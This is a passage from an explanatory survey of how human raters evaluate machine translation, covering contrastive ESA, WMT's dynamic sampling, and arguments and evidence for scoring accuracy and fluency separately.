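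They also write that the new version made the ranking of systems more stable, meaning that part of the data reproduced the full ranking more closely. Their figures don't support this. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the old version scored 0.964 and the new one 0.962.

#### Three translations instead of one

In the larger trial, showing three translations instead of one cut the time per segment by 31% and the gap between raters from 20.0 to 17.0 points. The gap for the same rater rose from 9.7 to 10.5 points, a difference within the margin of error. With two translations, it was clearly worse, at 14.1 points.

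Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, though the case for three over two or four is weak. The time is almost the same with two, and there is no obvious reason why raters would agree best with exactly three. When six annotators said how many translations they could handle at once, two said two, three said three and one said four. The time saved also depended on the material. With three translations, the time fell from 81.1 to 43.0 seconds for news but barely changed for social media, going from 55.4 to 55.7 seconds.

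When raters saw three translations at once instead of one, the differences between systems shrank by about as much as the disagreement between raters did. The averages of the best and worst systems were 22.4 points apart when translations appeared alone and 18.7 points apart when three were on the screen. The lower disagreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the systems were easier to tell apart. The stability of the ranking did rise slightly, from 0.802 to 0.813, so showing three translations probably gave a small improvement on top of the time saved.

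Raters marked fewer errors when they saw translations together, 1.5 per segment with three translations compared with 1.9 with one, and their scores were about four points higher on average. They may have missed more errors, or a second translation may have shown them that an unusual wording was correct. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when raters saw each translation alone and third when they saw three or four together. This would fit the second explanation, but only a point or so separated the human translation from competing translations in the first ranking.

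The choice of raters mattered more than any of these changes. With the same instructions and one translation on the screen, the small trial's raters took 167.3 seconds per segment and differed by 13.4 points, while the large trial's raters took 77.8 seconds and differed by 20.0 points. The two trials used partly different systems, but that is unlikely to explain why one group took about twice as long.

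#### Position and neighbours

Zouhar and colleagues shuffled the order of translations shown on the same screen, where a translation's position and neighbouring translations might affect its score. They found almost no difference between the scores given at each position.

The same system appeared beside different rivals on different screens, so they then compared its scores beside more similar and less similar translations. When neighbouring translations are similar, the rater may already know which errors to look for and mark more of them. Scores beside more similar translations were 0.2 points lower on average, but ranged from 1.1 points lower to 0.4 points higher depending on the number of translations and how the researchers measured similarity.

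Showing a translation beside better ones had a more consistent effect, lowering its score in every set-up by 0.2 to 1.4 points, or about half a point on average. That is small, but the top two systems in the three-translation test were only 0.6 points apart. Over many screens, random grouping places every system's translations beside a similar mix of others, so most of the effect should cancel out in the averages.

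### WMT 2026: contrastive and dynamic

WMT (2026) announced contrastive human evaluation for 2026 and planned to have people rate every submitted system except obviously broken ones. In earlier years it had used automatic metrics to drop weak systems before the human evaluation. To keep the cost down, it planned to have people rate the weaker systems "less and less" as results came in. The organisers' results paper, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

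Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, describe how such sampling can work. Several of them also organise WMT. Every system first gets some ratings, which produce a provisional ranking. After that, a program chooses which system to rate next, with a probability proportional to

1 / current rank

With four systems, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the top-ranked system gets 48% of new ratings and the others get 24%, 16% and 12%. The program updates the ranking after each rating. This split is optimal if getting the top places right matters most and every system's scores vary equally. The scores didn't vary equally in their data, so they also tested a method that assigns ratings where they will make the ranking more certain.

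Unequal sampling brings back a problem that Knowles had found in earlier WMT data, since systems no longer get scores on the same texts. Suppose (an invented case) that system A scores 80 on an easy document and 60 on a hard one, while B is rated only on the easy one and scores 78. The averages are 70 and 78, so B appears better, although A beat it on the only document they share. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues correct for this by assuming that

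score = quality of the system + difficulty of the text + random error

and using the existing ratings to fill in the missing ones. B was two points behind A on the easy document, so the program predicts 58 for B on the hard one. The averages become 70 and 68, and A is ahead. The correction works only if a text that is harder for one system is about equally harder for the others.

Combining dynamic sampling with cESA could also make random grouping less effective against neighbour effects. If strong systems get more of the later ratings, they will appear beside other strong systems more often, which tends to lower their scores slightly. This should hardly affect the ranking of the top systems, since they would all have similar neighbours, but it could make their lead over weaker systems look smaller.

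#### The released ratings

Kanojia and colleagues analysed the ratings that WMT released, which cover 23 language pairs and 48 systems. Across 102,060 items, 383 annotators marked 561,481 errors, 49.1% of them major. WMT had trouble finding enough annotators for some languages. In July the organisers of its metrics test reported that they couldn't obtain ratings for English–Korean and might not get any for English–Japanese. The later release included both, although English–Korean had far fewer rated documents.

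Kanojia and colleagues had entered a system of their own, called PseudoRef, which used automatic metrics to choose among machine translations. Its place depended on how they averaged the scores:

| Method of averaging | PseudoRef's score | PseudoRef's place of 44 | Place of post-edited translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over all segments | 75.8 | 13 | 8 |
| Within each document, then over documents | 67.4 | 20 | 2 |

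Post-edited translations are machine translations that a person has corrected. Averaging by segment and averaging by document give such different results because raters scored each spoken document as a single item but scored some software documents in as many as 37 pieces. Spoken material made up 19.8% of PseudoRef's rated segments and 66.1% of its documents, and PseudoRef did worst on it. WMT doesn't specify in its release which average is official. Neither is obviously right, because averaging by segment gives long documents more influence than short ones, while averaging by document gives them equal influence.

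Translations written by people from scratch came first on both averages. The comparison is rough, because human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied, and raters scored different texts for different systems. A simple count of errors can also mislead. Translations from scratch had more marked errors per segment than post-edited ones (1.22 compared with 0.81) but fewer major errors (0.30 compared with 0.36).

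### What the final score covers

The wording of the final question changed between the first ESA experiment and cESA. The table gives the instructions in shortened form.

| Quality | ESA, 2024 | cESA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 100: perfect meaning and grammar | 85–100: complete meaning, perfectly natural, little or no proofreading |
| Good | 66: most of the meaning, few grammar mistakes | 65–80: nearly complete meaning, mostly natural, light proofreading |
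| Middling | (no label) | 45–60: main ideas, uneven naturalness, substantial revision |
| Poor | 33: some of the meaning, hard to follow, perhaps poor grammar | 25–40: part of the meaning, often unnatural, major rewriting |
| Worst | 0: almost no meaning left | 0–20: meaning violated or text incoherent, needs a new translation |

The short labels on the 2024 slider mentioned only how much meaning the translation preserved, except for "Perfect" at the top. The longer instructions already included grammar, and unnatural style lowered the score in the tutorial. In cESA, the description of every level except the lowest covers naturalness and how much editing the translation needs. In their small trial, Zouhar and colleagues compared cESA with an ESA scale that had "Flawed" at 33 and "Good" at 66, a different scale from the one Kocmi and colleagues had tested in 2024.

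Like SQM, the cESA scale has no obvious score for a translation that keeps all of the meaning but reads badly throughout, because the translation's meaning belongs in the 85–100 range and its language in the 25–40 range. A fluent translation that reverses one important fact is also hard to score, because it might need only one word changed, which counts as light proofreading, but it violates the meaning of the source.

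In 2026 the score also covered a third quality, whether the translation followed instructions. WMT gave the systems instructions on formality, terminology, file format, the writer's style and similar matters, and counted failure to follow them as a translation error. An accurate, natural translation could therefore lose points for using an informal "you" when the instructions called for a formal one.

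The marked errors don't show whether a problem is one of adequacy or fluency. Annotators chose only a severity, and Kanojia and colleagues found the category field empty for all 561,481 errors. Severity is a poor substitute for a category, because WMT's definition of a major error includes both incorrect information and wording that confuses the reader. A developer can see which passages raters marked, but someone has to reread them to learn whether the translation has the wrong meaning or is badly worded.

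## Separate accuracy and fluency scores return, 2024 to 2026

A translation with an ESA score of 75 can be accurate but clumsily worded, or fluent but wrong in a detail. This is a minor problem when one system is better in every respect. Among strong systems, though, the more accurate one is often less fluent, so their ranking on a single score depends on how much weight the rater gives each quality. From 2024, several research groups used this argument to call for separate scores again, usually named accuracy (another word for adequacy) and fluency.

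### How the weights choose the winner

Suppose (an invented case) that system A scores 90 for accuracy and 70 for fluency, while system B scores 80 and 82. If w is the weight on accuracy, a system's total is

total = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × fluency

Equal weights give A 80 and B 81, so B wins. A weight of 0.7 on accuracy gives A 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 = 84 and B 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 82 = 80.6, so A wins. The two systems tie when the weight on accuracy is about 0.55. An organiser who asks for one overall score doesn't know whether raters give accuracy more or less weight than that, and raters may differ.

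A system that scored 78 and 68 would rank below both A and B however the two scores were weighted, so a single score is enough to rank it. The objection to single scores applies only when each of two systems is better on one quality. This is still common. Shayegh and colleagues found it in 26% to 33% of system pairs in recent WMT data.

### Better together, yet at each other's expense

WMT had dropped separate scores partly because they were highly correlated, which seems to leave little room for a trade-off. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, argue that a correlation and a trade-off can exist in the same data. In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when someone pools the groups. Here is an invented case with two translations of each of two sentences:

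| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, version 1 | 24 | 22 |
| Easy sentence, version 2 | 22 | 24 |
| Hard sentence, version 1 | 14 | 12 |
| Hard sentence, version 2 | 12 | 14 |

For each sentence, the more accurate translation is less fluent. But across all four translations, accuracy and fluency have a correlation of 0.92, because both translations of the hard sentence score low on both.

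For example, WMT systems translated "I issued you a refund of the book" into German in eight ways. "Ich stellte Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches aus" scored 25 out of 25 for accuracy but 23 for fluency, because that past tense usually belongs in formal writing. "Ich gab Ihnen eine Rückerstattung des Buches" scored 25 for fluency but 23 for accuracy, because "gab" (gave) is less exact than "issued". Across the eight translations, the accuracy and fluency scores correlate at about −0.76.

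For each of 11,219 WMT segments, Lim and colleagues calculated the correlation between accuracy and fluency across about ten translations, using scores derived from MQM errors. Most of these correlations were negative, but the scores pooled across segments had a correlation of 0.392. In a collection of translations by learners, most of the correlations for individual segments were also negative, and the pooled correlation was close to zero.

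They also give a reason to expect a trade-off. Let x be the source and y a translation. The probability of the source given the translation, p(x|y), stands for accuracy, and the probability of the translation as a piece of text, p(y), stands for fluency. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x|y) + log p(y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

For a given source, log p(x) is fixed. If a translator considers only good translations, for which p(y|x) is about equally high, the right-hand side hardly changes, so accuracy can rise only if fluency falls.

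This argument depends on leaving out bad translations. In simulations by Lim and colleagues, the trade-off was stronger among the best 10% of candidates than among all of them. The argument is therefore a good description of choosing between good translations, but it doesn't imply that correcting a mistranslation usually makes a sentence clumsier.

The human scores may also exaggerate the trade-off. An MQM annotator puts each error in one category, so an odd word choice lowers either the accuracy score or the fluency score. Two translations with equally odd words can appear to have opposite strengths because the annotator classified the errors differently. Across WMT segments, the strength of the trade-off measured with probabilities had almost no correlation (0.022) with its strength measured with human scores.

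### The most accurate system at each level of naturalness

Lim and colleagues compared translations of single segments. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, make a similar argument about whole systems, adapting a theory from image restoration. They define accuracy as

A = −(average of Δ)

where Δ measures how far a translation is from the meaning of the source, a reference or both. Their definition of naturalness is

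N = −D(Q, R)

where Q is the distribution of everything the system writes, R is the distribution of ordinary text in the target language, and D is a distance between the two. N is zero, its highest value, if nobody could reliably tell the system's output from ordinary text. A program that ignored its input and printed random German news sentences could achieve that, so naturalness alone is worthless.

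A(N) is then the highest accuracy that any system with a naturalness of at least N can reach. Flamich and colleagues prove two things about it:

- **It never rises as N rises.** A stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from, so the best of them can't be more accurate than before.
- **It is concave, provided that D is convex in Q.** Someone could mix two systems by choosing between them at random for each source. The mixture has their average accuracy and at least their average naturalness, so the curve can't sag below a straight line between two of its points. Near the natural end of the curve, each further gain in naturalness therefore tends to cost more accuracy.

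A flat line would satisfy both conditions, and it would mean that a system could become more natural without losing accuracy. To rule that out, Flamich and colleagues argue that the most accurate system would be perfectly natural only if its output had exactly the same distribution as ordinary text. They consider this extremely unlikely, because what counts as natural German shouldn't depend on which language people are translating from. Their argument is persuasive, but it doesn't show whether the loss of accuracy is large or negligible. They expect it to be small for close languages such as Spanish and Catalan.

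Their example is the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". The translation "My teacher is nice" is natural English but doesn't convey that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" does convey this, but few English speakers would phrase it that way.

The theory applies to a system's output as a whole, so a single translation can still be perfectly accurate and perfectly fluent. Flamich and colleagues connect the theory to ordinary ratings by showing that an average fluency score roughly estimates a distance like D if ordinary text always gets full marks. Raters rarely give full marks that consistently, as the scores for human originals in Manning and colleagues' survey showed.

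#### Evidence from WMT 2024

To estimate the curve, Flamich and colleagues generated 1,024 German translations of each English sentence in the WMT 2024 test set. They used automatic metrics to pick the best one under each of many weightings of accuracy and naturalness. The average scores formed a falling, concave curve, which they take as confirmation of the theory. But this is weak evidence, because choosing the highest weighted total at each weighting produces a curve of that shape from almost any set of candidates.

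The human MQM scores are more informative. Among the weaker WMT systems, better adequacy went with better fluency, but among the strongest it went with worse fluency, most clearly for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. Part of this pattern is also unavoidable, because if no system in a leading group beats another on both scores, the one with better adequacy in any pair must have worse fluency. Still, the systems in that group are the hardest for a campaign to rank.

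Unbabel's system had the best automatic scores in 2024, but human raters preferred other systems. Flamich and colleagues think its developers had optimised it for Comet, a learned metric that compares a translation with the source and a reference. The system's translations had strong adequacy but weaker fluency.

### Two sliders after marking errors

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* introduced RATE, a protocol in which raters score accuracy and fluency directly. The rater highlights each error, gives it a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and then gives the whole segment the two scores. The table gives a shortened version of the instructions for these scores.

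| Score | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | Almost no errors of meaning | Reads like text written in the language |
| 70–89 | A few minor problems of meaning | Minor problems of style or expression |
| 50–69 | Some notable problems of meaning | Noticeably awkward or unnatural |
| 30–49 | Substantial distortions | Many grammatical errors or unnatural constructions |
| 0–29 | Critical errors or much missing | Very hard to understand |

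A translation that keeps all of the meaning but is terribly written has no obvious place on the cESA scale. With separate scores, it could get 95 for accuracy and 35 for fluency.

The researchers tested RATE on English–Russian texts from WMT 2024. Thirteen professional linguists rated eight translations of each of 497 segments, one by a person and seven by the highest-rated machine systems, for a total of 3,976 translations. In-house raters scored the same translations with ESA. These raters were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they didn't need a degree or experience in translation.

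| | WMT's ESA | In-house ESA | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per translated segment | 34 seconds | 2.46 minutes | 6.31 minutes |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Groups that the scores separated | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Groups that the marked errors separated | 4 | 5 | 8 |

WMT's scores for these segments put seven of the eight versions in one group. The RATE scores, which average accuracy and fluency, separated the versions into seven groups. The second slider does not explain this separation, because the average is a single score and the in-house raters, who gave only one score, had already separated the versions into six groups.

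The WMT and RATE columns differ in raters, time and protocol. The researchers admit that the same people should ideally have used every protocol, but they couldn't afford this. Even the in-house ESA differed from WMT's, because its raters saw all eight translations together, which may have affected their ratings. In Popov and colleagues' later study, raters without translation training found 39.3% of the experts' errors when they saw two translations together and 31.8% when they saw one at a time.

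The linguists marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators marked, while WMT's annotators marked only 21% of the errors that the linguists marked. The 90% is inflated because a segment in which WMT's annotators marked nothing counted as a perfect match. The linguists also marked only 65% of the errors that the in-house raters marked, so working slowly and carefully did not make annotators agree on the errors.

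### Whether machines lead in accuracy

The per-attribute scores are the strongest argument for RATE's second slider.

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80.81 | 87.08 | 83.94 |
| Dubformer | 83.65 | 84.08 | 83.87 |
| Claude-3.5 | 82.39 | 78.80 | 80.60 |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 76.06 | 81.05 | 78.56 |
| Yandex | 73.87 | 82.82 | 78.34 |
| GPT-4 | 78.12 | 74.81 | 76.47 |
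| ONLINE-G | 71.48 | 77.26 | 74.37 |
| Llama3-70B | 71.36 | 68.98 | 70.17 |

Two machine systems scored higher than the human translation for accuracy, but none did for fluency. The researchers conclude that the best systems may now translate more accurately than people but still less fluently.

The average doesn't show this difference, and the order at the top is very sensitive to the weights. With equal weights, the human translation leads Dubformer by less than a tenth of a point. Dubformer takes the lead once the accuracy weight reaches about 0.52, while Claude-3.5 would need an accuracy weight of about 0.84 to pass the human translation. Accuracy and fluency scores put 8 of the 28 pairs (29%) in opposite orders, in line with what Shayegh and colleagues found.

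The conclusion about how people and machines compare is less well supported than the scores. Five of the seven machine systems were less accurate than the human translation. But the study has only one human translation of each text, in one language pair, so it can't show how a better translator, or one with more time, would have done. A professional may also deliberately leave out a detail or rephrase a sentence to make it read well. Under the instructions, not every omission was an error, but raters still had to decide which ones were.

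In Läubli and colleagues' 2018 experiment, professionals preferred human translations for fluency even in isolated sentences, which supports the fluency half of the claim. The accuracy half also agrees with the in-house ESA raters, who ranked Dubformer first, Claude-3.5 second and the human translation third, the same top three as in RATE's accuracy scores.

Five of RATE's six authors work at Yandex, whose system was one of the seven. There is little sign that this influenced the result, since the Yandex system came fifth under both RATE's average and WMT's original scores. But giving fluency more weight helps the system, because it came sixth for accuracy and third for fluency.

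### Recent agreement on each score

Some researchers regard fluency as more subjective than accuracy, and one small study seems to support them. Bayarsaikhan, Kim and Chang (2026), in *CoPiT*, tested systems that translate Mongolian from its traditional script. They had six people per target language score 14 systems' translations of 12 sentences from 1 to 5. They measured agreement between the raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to that expected by chance.

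| Target language | Alpha, adequacy | Alpha, fluency | Pairs of fluency ratings within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.630 | 0.263 | 73% |
| Korean | 0.639 | 0.274 | 78% |
| Russian | 0.618 | 0.635 | 81% |

Bayarsaikhan and colleagues attribute the low values to fluency being subjective and find it reassuring that many ratings were close. But two people choosing ratings at random on a five-point scale would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

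Subjectivity alone can't explain why agreement was so much higher for Russian. The raters were native Mongolian speakers judging whether text in a second language sounded natural, and some groups may have known theirs better than others. The systems' average fluency scores also varied more in Russian, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, compared with about 0.8 in English and Korean, and alpha tends to be lower when the texts are more alike. Agreement even varied within Korean, from 0.135 in one batch of ratings to 0.578 in another.

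Other recent studies found no such gap. In *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026), which covers a language of northeast India, two trained raters scored 50 translations and reached a kappa of 0.67 on both scales. With an untrained native speaker, kappa fell to 0.13. Popov and colleagues had professional linguists compare 300 pairs of English–Russian translations. One expert's scores favoured the same translation as the other experts' in 67.3% of cases for accuracy and 70.0% for fluency. Raters' training seems to matter at least as much as the choice of question.

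However, the same experts agreed more often (75.3%) on a single total calculated from their marked errors than on either of the separate scores.

Separate scores can still show which aspect of a translation improved, which a total can't. *Length-Adaptive Decoding for Masked Diffusion Machine Translation* (Zhan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of choosing a translation's length before the system writes it. Three professional translators rated 100 Chinese–English sentences from 1 to 5, translated with and without the new method. Adequacy rose by 0.50 points and fluency by only 0.11, which was not significant. The pattern was the same for each translator. This fits the researchers' explanation that the old method sometimes left too little room for the whole message.

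### Halo effects, blurred boundaries and cost

Under RATE, the same person gives both scores one after the other, which could cause a halo effect, but the data provide some evidence against a strong effect. Fluency scores fell as the number of language errors rose (rank correlation −0.61) but were only weakly correlated with the number of meaning errors (−0.27). Accuracy scores showed the reverse pattern, with correlations of −0.21 for language errors and −0.65 for meaning errors. But the raters had just sorted the errors into those categories, so they may simply have been keeping their scores consistent with their own labels.

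A stricter design has raters score fluency and accuracy in separate tasks. In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026), a study of Romansh, raters judged fluency one segment at a time without the source, then accuracy one document at a time with the source. The drawback is that raters have to read the translations twice.

Splitting the tasks doesn't settle which errors belong to which score. RATE's instructions include a Russian translation that seems to say that the actress Rachel Brosnahan will play both Lois Lane and Clark Kent. The instructions classify this as a fluency error because readers can work out what the sentence must mean, but another rater could reasonably call it a serious accuracy error. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which presents criteria for judging explanations, leaves out fluency because it found that earlier studies had almost never defined the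 term for raters, and that one published definition overlapped with its own criteria for grammar and conciseness.

Scoring accuracy and fluency separately also adds work, especially in large evaluations. *COILD* (2026) used separate five-point scales for 40 translation directions between Indian languages. Each direction had 400 sentences translated by four systems, and two raters scored each translation, so each scale required 128,000 scores. In the earlier crowd experiments, fluency was the quicker of the two to rate.

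RATE costs far more than plain scales. Popov and colleagues estimate that one pass over 10,000 translated segments costs $48,920 with professional experts and about $6,500 with raters who have no translation training. Most of the money probably goes to finding and classifying errors, which would also be necessary in a protocol with one final score. The researchers did not time the scoring separately, so the cost of adding the second slider is unknown.
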